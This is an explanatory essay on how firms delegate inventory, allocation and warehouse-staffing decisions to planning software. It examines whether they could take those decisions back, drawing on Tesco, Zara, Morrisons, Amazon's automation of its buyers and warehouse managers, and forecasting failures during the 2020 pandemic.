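# Handing supply chain decisions to algorithms, and whether firms can take them back

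## How planning software runs a supply chain, and what taking control back would mean

A supply chain consists of the suppliers, warehouses, vehicles and shops through which goods reach customers. Keeping it stocked means estimating every day how much of each product customers will want, and deciding how much to order, when to order it, and which shop or warehouse should receive it. Employees used to do this work. Since the 1990s, large firms have passed more and more of it to planning software, meaning any program that forecasts demand and then recommends or makes ordering and distribution decisions. Older programs apply short statistical formulas. Newer ones use machine learning, in which the program derives its rules from past data.

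Passing a decision to software in this way is delegation, and firms differ in how completely they have done it. Whether a firm could take the decision back is a separate question, which people easily confuse with how well the software performs and whether the firm is willing to pay to do without it. Software can perform well or badly whether or not the firm could manage without it, and some firms could manage without it but won't pay what that costs.

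### One product, from the till to the shelf

*Removing bullwhip from the Tesco supply chain* (Potter and Disney, 2010) describes the automated ordering system that Tesco, Britain's largest grocer, introduced around the turn of the century. The description is detailed enough to follow a product, such as a tin of baked beans, through the system.

The software starts with sales data from each store's tills and a recorded stock figure. That figure can differ from the stock on the shelf because of theft, wrong deliveries from the depot, misread barcodes, or deliveries left unopened in the back room. An employee who orders by walking the aisle can see the difference. Tesco's software inferred shortages from missing sales. If a product showed no sales for a significant time, the program flagged it as out of stock regardless of the recorded figure, added an estimate of the lost sales to the demand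 history, and sent the store manager a message to check the shelf.

The next step is the forecast, which planners have long based on recent averages and their own judgement. *Supply Chain Planning 2026*, a Boston Consulting Group report (Garro, Caffrey and colleagues, 2026), describes a medical products company where some regional teams had still been calculating moving averages in spreadsheets and adjusting them by hand. When the company centralised the work and let software pick the best-fitting model for each product and region, forecast accuracy rose from about 65% to above 75%. Tesco's program blended average sales over one, three and seven days. It gave more weight to the seven-day average for milk, which sells steadily, and to the previous day's sales for ice lollies, which depend on the weather. A category manager then checked the forecasts daily and changed them for holidays, promotions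 or a World Cup, and a store manager in Cardiff could warn that a big match would increase beer sales.

Much of that human input now reaches the software as data. At Morrisons, another British grocer, the ordering system takes in weather forecasts and public holidays directly, according to the trade magazine Chain Store Age. Cohen, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, a joint statement by 42 researchers and practitioners, that the most advanced forecasting models use hundreds of variables. They also doubt that the last small gains in accuracy matter much. Whether the forecast is 63.5 units or 65.3 makes no practical difference when the product ships in cases of 24. This is mildly encouraging for a firm considering a return to cruder forecasts, at least in ordinary weeks.

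The third step is the order. Replenishment, which means ordering goods to replace what customers have bought, often rests on a rule that students of the subject meet in their first weeks. Willems (2001), in *Inventory Basics*, sets it out. A firm watches its stock, counting both what it holds and what it has already ordered, and places a new order when the total falls to a set level:

reorder point = mean daily demand × lead time + z × daily standard deviation × √(lead time)

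Lead time is the wait between placing an order and receiving the goods. The first half of the formula covers what customers will probably buy during that wait. The second half is safety stock, held in case they buy more. The standard deviation measures how much sales swing from day to day, and z reflects how cautious the firm wants to be. If daily demand follows the usual bell curve, a z of 1.645 means that the stock lasts until the delivery arrives in 95% of order cycles.

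Suppose a warehouse ships an average of 100 cases of beans a day, with a standard deviation of 20, and the supplier takes nine days to deliver. Expected demand over those nine days is 900 cases. The safety stock is 1.645 × 20 × 3, or about 99 cases, so the reorder point is about 999. The formula uses 3, the square root of nine, because busy and slow days partly cancel out, so demand over nine days varies only three times as much as demand over one day.

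A clerk can do this on paper. The difficulty is in the assumptions, which Willems states at the outset: demand keeps the same average and spread, and the supplier delivers on time. If demand jumps to 150 cases a day, 999 cases last less than seven days, and the warehouse is empty for more than two days before the lorry arrives. Safety stock protects only against ordinary variation around the old average, so a person or a program has to notice when the average changes.

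The count of goods on order can also be wrong. In the experiments in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), some shipments never arrived, but the ordering formula kept counting them as stock in transit, so it recommended ordering too little. A language model that reviewed the formula's figures sometimes missed the problem, and the human participants then raised the order themselves.

Tesco used variants of such rules. For fresh food, the order equalled the forecast because no stock would carry over. Slow-selling goods with a long life had a reorder point, and the system topped up fast-selling ones to a target level as often as three times a day. Much more elaborate methods now exist, but Cohen and colleagues say that firms still rely mainly on simple rules like these. They think the case for learning-based methods is strongest when a decision depends on many variables or conditions keep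 changing.

Hand methods gave way most visibly in allocation, the division of available stock among stores or warehouses. In 2005 a large team of warehouse employees at the fashion chain Zara went through shipment requests from every store. INFORMS's *Zara Uses Operations Research to Reengineer Its Global Distribution Process* says this involved several million shipment decisions, due within a few hours. Zara then adopted an optimisation model, a program that searches for the set of shipments with the highest predicted sales. *Inventory Management of a Fast-Fashion Retail Network* reports that in a controlled pilot the model raised sales by 3% to 4%, worth $275 million in 2007. That is a rough estimate of the sales Zara would lose by returning to the old procedure, and perhaps a low one, since Zara would no longer have the team that ran it.

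Gains from newer software tend to be smaller because it replaces other software. *JD.com Improves Fulfillment Efficiency with Data-driven Integrated Assortment Planning and Inventory Allocation* (2025) presents an algorithm for the Chinese online retailer's daily transfers between warehouses, which raised the share of demand that the receiving warehouses could meet by 1.05%. That gain is worth money over millions of orders a week, but it gives a firm much less reason to fear going back to an older method than the Zara figure does.

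### Who has the last word

The same formula can sit behind very different divisions of power between staff and software, and it is useful to separate four stages.

In the mildest arrangement, the software proposes an order of, say, 999 cases, and nothing happens until an employee accepts it. *Flowr* (2026) describes such an arrangement for supermarket chains. An AI program drafts the plan for which store gets what and when the trucks leave, and a person approves it before any instruction reaches the warehouse. Coordinators used to draft these plans in spreadsheets under time pressure. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, which covered 19,417 combinations of product and store in one supermarket chain, found that store managers consistently modified the orders the system advised.

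At the next stage, the software acts on its recommendation unless an employee overrides it by changing or rejecting that recommendation. Orders go out by default, so an employee has to notice a mistake in time to stop it. In Mexico City, for example, a Walmart system automatically reroutes surplus stock to the stores that need it most, and the company credits the system with savings of more than $55 million (Walmart, 2025). A Walmart manager told Supply Chain Dive that such systems correct problems "without requiring constant manual intervention", which does not rule out occasional intervention.

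In the third stage, an employee who wants to override the program must first persuade a superior or another department to approve it. The program itself may not have changed, but disagreeing with it now takes more time and puts the employee's reputation at risk, so a buyer with hundreds of products will do so only for the worst errors.

Finally, there may be no override. An employee who thinks the order is wrong can only correct a faulty input or ask the engineers to change the program. Press accounts rarely make clear whether a firm has gone this far. Chain Store Age calls ordering at Morrisons fully automated for every store and product, but a store manager might still be able to change a quantity.

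A firm's official stage can differ from its real one. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) distinguish a system's authority, which is the set of decisions it may make, from its autonomy, which is how independently it makes them in practice. A firm can keep every approval step while its staff approve everything. Hosseini Dolatabad, in *Why Supply Chains Still Need Humans in the AI Era*, suggests one reason: employees may follow a recommendation because contradicting it feels professionally risky. Such a firm is officially at the advice stage, but its staff get little practice in deciding.

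Planners may also rely on a system less than their firm intended. In a Boston Consulting Group survey of more than 180 planning leaders in late 2025, over 70% of companies had invested in advanced planning systems. But Garro and colleagues report that only a fraction of the intended planners use them consistently, and many others go back to spreadsheets or older tools. Planning without people remained an aspiration. The consultants treat the spreadsheet use as a failure of adoption, and it does reduce the return on the investment. But a firm that lost its system could fall back on the planners who still work with spreadsheets or older tools.

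### What a firm needs in order to go back

Manual fallback means running orders, allocation or dispatch by hand when the software is unavailable or nobody trusts it. It requires skilled people, written procedures, data they can use outside the system, and enough working hours to make all the decisions. If a firm lacks any one of these, the others cannot make up for it.

The skill lies in judging whether 999 is still the right number for beans next week, given a rival's promotion or a supplier who has started to answer the phone less often. Keeping people in practice at this costs money. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a firm deciding how much work to leave with an employee whom the AI outperforms. Leaving more work with the employee lowers output today but preserves skill for when the AI fails. As the AI becomes more reliable, failure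 becomes less likely, which weakens one reason to pay for people who could take over from it, and their skills fade without use. The result is theoretical, with no supply chain data behind it.

Written procedures matter because the working logic of an ordering system is often found in its code and in what the few specialists who maintain it remember. Potter and Disney needed 20 hours of interviews with Tesco's developers, spread over three months, to reconstruct the logic of Tesco's system, which used seven different ordering algorithms. They were building a simulation, and a store clerk could manage with much less detail. *Assured autonomy* (2025) recommends keeping the classical inventory rules as fallback modes that people can understand, and a printed list of reorder points would be a crude version of that.

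Such a list is useless without data, and the reorder rule needs five numbers for each product. Average demand, its standard deviation and the lead time change slowly in normal times, so a firm could save them somewhere safe once a week. Stock on hand and stock on order change by the hour. If the only current stock figures are in the failed system, employees have to count shelves and call suppliers before they can apply any rule.

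Bad data can also undermine a system that is running normally. Garro and colleagues describe a medical technology company whose planning system overstated how much it needed to produce because its lead times and capacity limits were wrong. Planners relied on manual overrides to compensate. Correcting the inputs and tightening the planning process lowered the stated demand by about $100 million within months. If the company had switched to manual planning with the same lead times, its planners would have repeated part of the error.

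Outsiders most easily underestimate the staff hours a firm would need to take control back. Food Dive (2017) reported that the Morrisons system made over 13 million ordering decisions a day across 491 stores. Chain Store Age gives the range as 26,000 products, so this is roughly one decision per product per store per day. If each decision took a person ten seconds, the work would take about 36,000 hours a day, or nine people in every store working eight-hour shifts on nothing else.

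Yet Morrisons ordered by hand before 2016. Blue Yonder, which sold it the new system, describes the store teams' earlier ordering as slow, inconsistent and not always accurate. A seller would be expected to say this, but it is also plausible. Those teams presumably did not consider every product every day. Some of the 13 million decisions exist only because of automation, since deciding on everything daily makes sense only when each decision takes almost no effort.

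A firm going back to human decisions could therefore make them less often and hold more stock to compensate. When staff review a product at fixed intervals, the safety stock in Willems's formula has to cover the interval as well as the lead time. If the bean warehouse checks once a week, the safety stock has to cover 16 days instead of nine, so it rises from about 99 cases to 1.645 × 20 × 4, or about 132. Holding a third more safety stock thus cuts the number of reviews to a sixth or a seventh of what daily checking requires, as long as the building has room and the product keeps. Beans keep long enough for this, but spinach, with a shelf life of about two days at Tesco, does not.

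### Emergency, sustained and chosen reversal

Reversibility is the extent to which a firm can take back decisions it has delegated, and it depends heavily on how long the firm has to keep making those decisions itself.

An emergency reversal lasts days or weeks. The software is down, or its orders have become absurd, and the firm needs something workable by the next morning. It can repeat last week's orders, send every store the same mix, run down its safety stock and borrow staff from other jobs. The quality of these decisions hardly matters at first, but the firm needs to have the data and procedures ready beforehand because nobody has time to create them during the emergency.

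In a sustained reversal, which lasts months, those stopgaps stop working. Borrowed staff have to return to their own jobs. Last week's order is a poor guide once the season changes, and new products have no earlier order to copy. The firm now needs people who can forecast, and enough of them to cover holidays and sickness.

Chosen reversal means permanently dropping the software while it still works. The firm has time to hire and train planners and document procedures, so the obstacle is more likely to be money. It would have to pay for a restored planning department, write off its investment in the software, and lose any sales the software was adding. Delegation is practically irreversible when the firm could take decisions back in principle, but doing so would be too slow or too expensive. This judgement applies to a particular firm at a particular time, and a large enough failure could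 change it.

Poor performance alone is weak evidence of whether a firm could manage without its planning software. Tesco's ordering system overreacted to changes in sales and raised the daily variability of the workload at its regional depots by 185%. Potter and Disney traced the problem to three of the system's seven algorithms, which together handled 65% of sales by value, and Tesco changed the rules. Repairing the system was cheaper than abandoning it, so nobody had to find out whether Tesco could manage without it.

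For any firm whose software fails, misleads it or takes over from its staff, there are four questions to answer. Could the firm do the work itself? How soon after the failure could it produce its first usable orders? How much would this cost, including spoiled food, lost sales, extra stock and overtime? How long could the firm keep it up? The last question is the hardest to answer from real events, because firms restore their software as soon as they can. An outage that ends after ten days is evidence about ten days of manual work, but only weak evidence about whether the firm could have continued for another month.

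## Amazon, 2012 to 2026: how employees lost the right to override

Amazon's retail business buys goods from manufacturers and resells them. For years, employees called vendor managers did the buying. The vendor manager for Tide detergent, for example, worked out how much each Amazon warehouse needed and when, negotiated the price and placed the orders. Software now makes or prepares most of these decisions. Amazon has never gone back to buying by hand, so nobody has measured how long that would take. But its managers and former employees have described the handover in unusual detail, including a stage outsiders rarely see, when buyers needed permission to override the software.

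### From a forecast on the screen to a target

In 2011 Amazon had revenue of nearly $48 billion, but its teams still managed stock with spreadsheets. That year Deepak Bhatia joined the group automating this work, which he later led. In Amazon Science's *Solving some of the largest, most complex operations problems*, he recalls that the product range was already so wide that the people in charge had only an "illusion of control".

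The next year, senior managers asked whether software could take over the vendor managers' forecasting, pricing and purchasing. Staff called the effort Project Yoda, because Amazon would use the Force instead of people. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz tells the story in TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from his book *Always Day One*. Ralf Herbrich, who arrived in November 2012 as director of machine learning, told Kantrowitz that textbook methods worked on perhaps 100 or 1,000 products, but Amazon had 20 million. The methods failed on products that customers bought only occasionally, because a few scattered sales give a program little to learn from. Herbrich's team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with what human buyers had achieved.

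Bhatia's group also ran a live test for several months, randomly assigning some media products to the new algorithms and leaving others with the buyers. Employees could still override the software, but did so for only a small percentage of decisions. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a simulation, because nobody could hand the software all the easy products, but Amazon Science gives no sales or stock figures from the trial.

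Amazon then added the forecasts to the vendor managers' ordering tools, which showed how many units the software expected each region to need. The managers were free to ignore the number, and many did, "setting back progress", as Kantrowitz put it in *How Amazon Automated Work and Put Its People to Better Use*, a 2020 article for Harvard Business Review. He assumes here that the software's orders were better than the ones the managers substituted.

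In 2015 Amazon renamed Project Yoda "Hands off the Wheel." Senior managers set targets for the share of retail employees' actions that the software should do alone. One former employee, whose target for 2016 was 80% of all activity, told Kantrowitz, "Something that you were incentivized to do, now you're being disincentivized to do."

If a brand told its vendor manager about a coming advertising campaign that was missing from the algorithm's data, the manager could at first simply raise the order. *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago*, a 2018 Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, cites former and current employees who said that managers later had to justify such changes, and that the pressure to automate made people reluctant to make them. In some cases, Kantrowitz found, the change needed approval from a category manager, who ran a whole section of the shop almost as its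 chief executive. A buyer whose override proved wrong had now left a written record of the mistake, but could let a bad order through and still be following the policy.

Amazon went further in some categories and automated them completely. Bhatia remembers a meeting in which someone proposed this and someone else replied that all hell would break loose. He says the systems kept more products in stock at lower cost. He dates the change to around 2014, a year before Hands off the Wheel got its name. The accounts are compatible if Amazon moved category by category, so that some buyers lost control while others were still getting their first forecasts.

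### Why each step looked sensible

Amazon's forecasts were improving quickly. In 2008 the company used standard statistical methods, which forecast demand for new and highly seasonal products poorly, so its engineers added separate components for seasons, price cuts and uncertainty. Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's forecasting algorithm* reports that a single neural network eventually replaced much of this system and improved accuracy 15-fold. That is Amazon's own figure, and the article does not say how Amazon measured accuracy.

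Part of the gain came from training the network on the error that matters in buying. Running out of a product and overstocking it have different costs, so the engineers used a penalty called quantile loss:

penalty = τ × (demand − forecast) if demand is higher than the forecast, and (1 − τ) × (forecast − demand) if it is lower

The number τ lies between 0 and 1. If τ is 0.9, a forecast that is ten units too low gets a penalty of 9 points, and one that is ten units too high gets a penalty of 1. The forecast with the smallest average penalty is then the quantity that demand will stay below 90% of the time. By design, a network trained this way produces a figure well above expected sales whenever shortages cost more than excess stock. A buyer who expects to sell 100 units and sees a recommendation of 140 may think it is an error and cut it. Some overrides probably happened for this reason, and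 managers had good reason to discourage those.

The work Amazon took away was also dull, and Bloomberg's sources said employees were glad to lose the stock spreadsheets. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, called the software "a better model", though she also told Kantrowitz that buyers had lost the freedom to plan their own holiday orders. Both journalists' main named sources are Kwon and Neil Ackerman, a former Amazon general manager who thinks human buyers usually order the wrong amount, so the two accounts support each other less than they seem to.

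Another reason, Herbrich told Harvard Business Review, was that a system couldn't learn unless it made its own decisions. This is partly right. Forecasting software can learn from sales no matter who chose the order, at least while the product stays in stock. But if the software recommends 500 units and a buyer orders 800, nobody finds out what would have happened with 500. So the software does need to act alone on enough products to test its decisions, but this argument doesn't require it to do so on nearly all of them.

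### Twenty million products

Herbrich thought people could have started Amazon's business without automation but could never have expanded it. He told Kantrowitz in TheWrap that a vendor manager could handle a few hundred products twenty years earlier, and that each now worked with 10,000 to 100,000. An Amazon spokesperson said his numbers were only an example and that readers shouldn't take them at face value.

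Amazon did keep people closely involved where there were few forecasts to make. According to conference slides by the Amazon scientist Tim Januschowski (2017), predicting total demand for Amazon's retail products involved a few series of figures, which many econometricians updated at most a few times a month and adjusted heavily. For individual products, each scientist was responsible for millions of series, which the software updated at least daily with a "hands-off" approach.

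If a buyer works 40 hours a week, or 2,400 minutes, and each product takes five minutes a week, the buyer can cover 480 products, which is close to Herbrich's "few hundred". Both inputs are assumptions, used for illustration.

| Products reviewed each week | Minutes per product | Full-time buyers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 5 | about 41,700 |
| 20 million | 1 | about 8,300 |
| 200,000 | 5 | about 420 |

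These figures are low because they exclude time for holidays, meetings and negotiation. They also count only one decision per product, although Amazon must also choose which warehouses receive the goods.

Bloomberg reported that the staff who negotiated with major brands earned six-figure salaries. At $100,000 each, 41,700 buyers would cost about $4.2 billion a year. Amazon could afford that in an emergency, but it could not hire that many people quickly. In 2018 it had just over 16,000 corporate vacancies in total worldwide. It would have had to recruit more than twice that number of buyers, then train them with help from the few employees who still remembered how to do the job.

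The last row of the table describes a more practical reversal. Amazon could have human buyers order the best-selling 1% of its products again and leave the rest to a simple reorder rule. This would take a few hundred people, fewer than many head offices employ. How much it protected Amazon would depend on how much of the company's sales came from that 1%. The reversal would be only partial, since software would still order the other 99%, though employees could understand and check its rule.

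A full return to manual ordering would be harder for Amazon than for Morrisons, whose store teams had ordered their whole range by hand before 2016. Amazon's range grew alongside its software, so it has never managed today's range by hand and would probably have to sell fewer products to do so. The number of forecasts has also kept rising. Amazon now forecasts demand for more than 400 million products a day, although this total is not directly comparable with Herbrich's 20 million because many of the products presumably belong to independent sellers, who decide how much to stock.

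Amazon's size makes these decisions hard to take back, and so does the way it has tied them together. In 2020, the year the pandemic forced it to limit how much independent sellers could restock, it introduced what it calls a multi-echelon system. This sets stock levels across products and layers of warehouses at once, allowing for uncertain demand, uncertain lead times and limited space. A buyer who orders an extra lorryload of detergent for one warehouse may therefore take space that the software had assigned to something else. Salal Humair, a vice president in the group, said that teams, systems and ways of coordinating all had to change while the business kept running. Inside Retail (2025) reports that the same group's software still determines buying and stock placement worldwide. To go back, Amazon would have to undo much of that reorganisation, again while continuing to operate.

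Amazon also could not easily return to its older software. Its new forecasting model outperformed a dozen earlier systems built for particular product lines, and engineers began retiring them. This was sensible, because the old arrangement was very hard to maintain. But employees had built their expert knowledge into those systems by deciding which products needed special treatment and which facts about them the models should consider. The version Amazon described in 2018 selected the relevant facts automatically. If it failed, Amazon would need both the older code and someone who remembered why certain products, such as winter coats, had their own rules.

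### Where the buyers went

A company that has reassigned its buyers can call them back for a while, so it matters what happened to the people who used to do the work.

According to Amazon, these employees moved to better jobs. Jeff Wilke, then head of its consumer business, told Kantrowitz that people freed from repetitive tasks could turn to invention. Amazon (2020) reproduced on its website Kantrowitz's judgement that the purpose was to reassign people to build new products, not to eliminate jobs. Many became product managers, who develop new products, or programme managers, who run groups of related projects.

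Former employees agree about the moves but emphasise what the retail team lost. One, whom Kantrowitz calls Tim, knew of product categories where the staff had fallen from 12 people to three in two years. He said that almost everyone he had known in retail was now a product or programme manager, and that "Nobody is really in a core retail function anymore." At a meeting about the automation targets, he suggested that the buyers were working themselves out of a job. People laughed, and the presenter eventually conceded that human involvement would decrease.

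Bloomberg reported that other employees left Amazon altogether. Some took jobs or consulting work with brands that wanted help selling on Amazon, and Kwon started a software company that offered the same kind of help. Amazon also carried out a rare round of layoffs in 2018, but the report does not give the number of buyers among those laid off. MIT Technology Review's *Amazon's automation goes white collar* described the result as a dwindling retail team.

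The two accounts are consistent, because reassigning nine of 12 buyers is good for the nine and still leaves only three to do the buying. Reassigning buyers also made the change easier to reverse than dismissing them would have. In 2018 Amazon could probably have brought back many former buyers who knew the suppliers and had placed orders by hand two or three years earlier. By 2026 that experience was about a decade old. Employees also had less assurance of being given new work. In June 2025 chief executive Andy Jassy sent staff a memo about AI that Quartz interpreted as a warning that their jobs might disappear.

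### The warehouse managers who switched it off

Amazon has twice tried a similar handover inside its warehouses, where software decides how many people should work at each station. A warehouse manager can see a queue of parcels growing, whereas a buyer in Seattle has to infer demand from figures.

Amazon's warehouse managers used to rely on Excel and instinct. From about 2014 the company flew its best spreadsheet users to Seattle, where engineers turned their methods into a program called AutoFlow. An early version recommended putting half an employee at one station and half at another. In spring 2019 executives told managers at a large warehouse near Seattle to follow AutoFlow's recommendations, which changed every 15 minutes, unless they saw something go wrong. Evan Shobe, who ran the shipping department there, told Bloomberg Businessweek in 2021 that the message was to "let the train run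 into the wall" so that others could learn from the crash. He believed his team did better than the software.

He may well have been right at first, because AutoFlow overreacted to small changes in demand, sending workers to new stations and back a couple of hours later. Amazon had accepted the bad months so that the program would improve, and it did. The company then moved troubleshooting from the warehouses to an office in Arizona, where each employee could watch several buildings at once. This saved labour but left fewer people on site whose job was to understand what the program was doing.

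In June 2026, Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* described the second attempt, a tool called Full Facility Load Balancing. It checks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers who should move from overstaffed stations to busier ones. Internal documents seen by Business Insider projected savings of nearly seven million working hours and $193 million a year. Amazon called the numbers inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

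In July, Business Insider reported from further documents and internal chat messages that managers kept ignoring or bypassing the staffing software. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), in Chinese, is the fullest retelling. Managers complained that the system cut staff after a brief dip in parcels and took people away from urgent work. One said its reassignments kept parcels circulating through the building that workers should have processed the first time. Another asked whether the system took into account that a tall, strong man was better at clearing a backlog than a small 67-year-old woman.

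Amazon's planners complained too, writing in their documents that some sites kept too many staff, altered time records to hide hours and exploited loopholes. Some managers also wanted to hold on to workers to protect output in their own areas. A manager may know which worker is faster, but the software can account for a shortage of people in the next area. A manager who overrides it can therefore be well informed about one part of a warehouse and still slow down the whole building.

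The planners concluded that recommendations alone would not change managers' behaviour. They proposed limits on how far a manager could depart from the software's figure, and they counted a fall in manual interventions as a measure of success. They wrote that "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026" (quoted in Shopifreaks, *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, 2026).

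Amazon said the premise of the report was wrong. It said that it was testing the tools at a few American sites, that managers remained responsible for staffing, and that the quotations came from an early planning document. It also said the chat channel had only a handful of managers and existed to collect criticism of the pilot. Even if all of this is true of the pilot, it leaves open what Amazon intended to do afterwards. The documents are good evidence that some people at Amazon planned to restrict overrides, but much weaker evidence about how common the conflict was. The stricter controls were still a plan when BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* covered the dispute in August.

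Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, a warehouse manager asked for it to be switched off immediately and promised to explain later. A product manager suspended it within minutes, which is direct evidence that enforcement could be reversed at that point. Warehouse managers could take over at once because they were on the floor and still made staffing decisions every day, and because Amazon could disable enforcement without shutting down the rest of the system. Amazon's retail buyers had been in much the same position in the early years, when they could ignore the forecast on their screens.

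### The record of disagreement

Amazon's planners also argued that they could not measure the staffing algorithm's accuracy unless managers had to follow it. Suppose the software assigns 12 people to a station and the manager sends 15. If the parcels leave on time, nobody knows whether 12 would have been enough. But if every manager has to follow the software, nobody finds out whether 15 would have worked better. Amazon had avoided both problems in its early buying trials by randomly leaving some products with human buyers. It could also leave randomly chosen warehouses or shifts to managers, but only while it still had managers who could do the staffing themselves.

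Overrides also produce useful information. A complete log entry contains the software's figure, the employee's figure, the reason for the change and what customers eventually bought. If buyers keep raising orders before advertising campaigns and the goods sell, engineers learn that they should add campaign dates to the model. If the goods pile up, they learn that buyers trust brands' claims too much. Because engineers can learn from mistaken overrides too, the entries are valuable whether or not overrides improve results on average.

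Employees could still dispute some forecasts indirectly. Herbrich said that vendor managers had gone from choosing quantities to diagnosing the inputs that produced them. His example was white socks, for which the forecasting system had produced no predictions. He thought socks should be easy to forecast and ordered a review, which found 58,000 colour categories in Amazon's data, many of them misspellings or variant names. Standardising the colours fixed the problem. Correcting an input can be better than overriding a forecast, since it repairs every affected forecast at once, but it works only for errors that someone can trace to an input. A buyer who suspects that a toy craze is about to end may have no way to enter that into the system.

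The log becomes less reliable well before overrides stop. Once employees have to justify each change, they stop recording small disagreements, and a target for automation discourages larger ones. Suppose the share of orders that buyers change falls from 20% to 2%. The software may have improved, or the buyers may have given up, and a manager can't tell which from the log alone. The low override rate in Amazon's first trials is better evidence of agreement, since overriding was still easy.

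Amazon has already had a related problem explaining its software's decisions. Humair said that hundreds of people answered questions from sellers and others about why stock levels had changed, and that answering them took hundreds of hours of manual investigation. A buyer who had picked the quantity could at least have explained her reasoning, even if it was poor.

A firm could record where its buyers disagree with the software without restoring their right to override it. Experienced buyers could write down their own order quantities for a random sample of products before seeing the software's. The software's orders would still go out unchanged. At five minutes each, 1,000 products a week would take about 83 hours, or roughly two full-time buyers. The comparison would be most useful in the first few years. After that, the buyers would not have placed a real order for a long time, and a growing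 gap between their figures and the software's might only mean that they were out of practice.

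## The disruptions of 2020 and 2021: when the forecasts stopped working

In late February 2020, as COVID-19 spread, searches for related products took less than a week to fill Amazon's top ten searches in several countries. Governments then closed schools, offices and restaurants, and people who used to eat out began cooking at home. Planning software bases its forecasts on past sales, which had become a poor guide to the following week's demand. Many suppliers also delivered late because their factories had closed or their workers were ill.

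People disagreed about how badly the software coped. *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*, the Benton Institute's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the consultancy Pactera Edge said "automation is in tailspin", while others described systems that were just about holding up, with employees making corrections when necessary. Empty shelves alone do not prove a common claim that goes further than Pactera Edge's, that firms had become dependent on algorithms and shelves emptied when the algorithms failed. A bad forecast can empty a shelf in a firm that could manage well without its software, and a shelf can also empty when the forecast is right.

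### Beans at 250 cases a day

The bean warehouse described earlier ships 100 cases a day, waits nine days for a delivery, and reorders when its stock falls to 999 cases. Suppose the stock reaches that level with all 999 cases in the building and nothing on order. The software places an order, and that same morning demand jumps to 250 cases a day and the supplier's lead time stretches to 16 days. The beans last four days, but the delivery doesn't arrive until the end of the sixteenth, so the stores get none for 12 days and the warehouse loses about 3,000 cases of sales.

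No forecast made that morning could have prevented those 12 days. A planner who knew demand would stay at 250 would have ordered more, but the bigger order would have arrived on the same day. The forecast affects only the size of that delivery and the ones after it.

Suppose the software forecasts by averaging the last 28 days. After a week of the new demand, it is averaging 21 old days with seven new ones:

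(21 × 100 + 7 × 250) ÷ 28 = 137.5 cases a day

Customers want nearly twice that. Even the 137.5 forecast assumes that the program counts cases stores ordered but didn't receive. If it counts only the 999 cases shipped, the forecast is about 111, because the data don't distinguish three days with nothing to ship from three days with no customers. Tesco's software added estimated lost sales to its demand history for this reason.

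The lead time is a second source of error. With a forecast of 137.5 and the old nine-day lead time, the reorder rule gives a level of about 1,336 cases. If an employee changes the lead time to 16 days, the rule gives 2,332 cases, which is still below the 4,132 the warehouse needs.

Now suppose that demand falls back to 100 after four weeks because customers' cupboards are full. Suppose also, for the table, that someone has corrected the lead time and that sales vary from day to day as much as before.

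| End of week | Actual daily demand | 28-day average | Reorder level the software sets | Reorder level the warehouse needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 137.5 | 2,332 | 4,132 |
| 2 | 250 | 175 | 2,932 | 4,132 |
| 4 | 250 | 250 | 4,132 | 4,132 |
| 5 | 100 | 212.5 | 3,532 | 1,732 |
| 6 | 100 | 175 | 2,932 | 1,732 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 1,732 | 1,732 |

The forecast becomes accurate just as the rush ends. A week later the software's stock target is twice what the warehouse needs, while orders from the rush are still arriving. Kahn (2020) warned of this second error in Fortune that March. A human analyst would certainly expect demand to crash once people had stocked up, he wrote, but an AI system would not.

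A shorter average recovers faster, with a ten-day average reaching 205 after one week and 250 after ten days. In ordinary times it is less accurate, typically missing true demand by about six cases a day instead of four, because a few busy days move it more. The better choice depends on how quickly demand will change, and in 2019 the long average was sensible. Many firms had made a similar choice with more complex methods. According to the consultancy Bain, most forecasting models used in operations are static, meaning that they estimate an effect, such as that of a discount, once and apply the estimate to the whole period. This tends to make them stable, but they miss sudden changes in how customers respond.

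### Who corrected the orders

Walmart's ordering system normally combines stock levels, past purchases and discounts to recommend how much of a product to buy. In April 2020 an anonymous Walmart supply chain manager said that the system's recommendations were changing more often and that staff were checking them more often. His account does not fully support the title of the Verge article that quotes him, *The algorithms big companies use to manage their supply chains don’t work*, because he described a system that Walmart was still using under closer supervision. Some instability in the recommendations is also desirable when demand is unstable. In the bean example, the correct reorder level more than quadruples overnight and then falls by more than half within five weeks.

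The Verge describes a clearer example of a bad order. A manufacturer's product sold 40% more than usual at a major retailer in March, and the retailer placed a huge order for April. The manufacturer already knew that demand had crashed, so an employee told the retailer to buy less, and the retailer adjusted its order. This is the error in the fifth week of the table. Joel Beal, whose analytics firm Alloy worked with the manufacturer, said he was seeing such cases "over and over". He did not name either company, and he had reason to notice such cases because he sells software that helps manufacturers follow demand. Futurism mentions an online retailer whose AI was also ordering stock that no longer matched what was selling.

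At Instacart, an American grocery delivery service, engineers changed the program instead of its individual recommendations. Instacart sends shoppers to other companies' stores and uses machine learning to predict whether each item will be on the shelf. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that the company's measure of the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% from mid-March. The engineers had been training the model on several weeks of data and now used at most ten days, a change much like shortening the average for beans. They also updated the predictions every hour rather than every three. By June accuracy had recovered to about 85%. Instacart needed a few people who understood the model to make these changes. People who could do the model's work by hand would have been little use, since it covered hundreds of millions of items.

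The clothing retailer Stitch Fix relied more on its employees. Its software recommends clothes to thousands of stylists, who decide what to send each customer. Pressman (2020) reports in *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior* that when sales of leggings, yoga pants and similar clothes rose 350% in a quarter, the stylists had to anticipate customers' tastes because the algorithms had fallen behind. The stylists could do this at once because they had never stopped making the final choice. Choosing clothes for a customer is different from ordering stock, but the stylists had the same advantage as Amazon's warehouse managers did when they switched off the staffing software.

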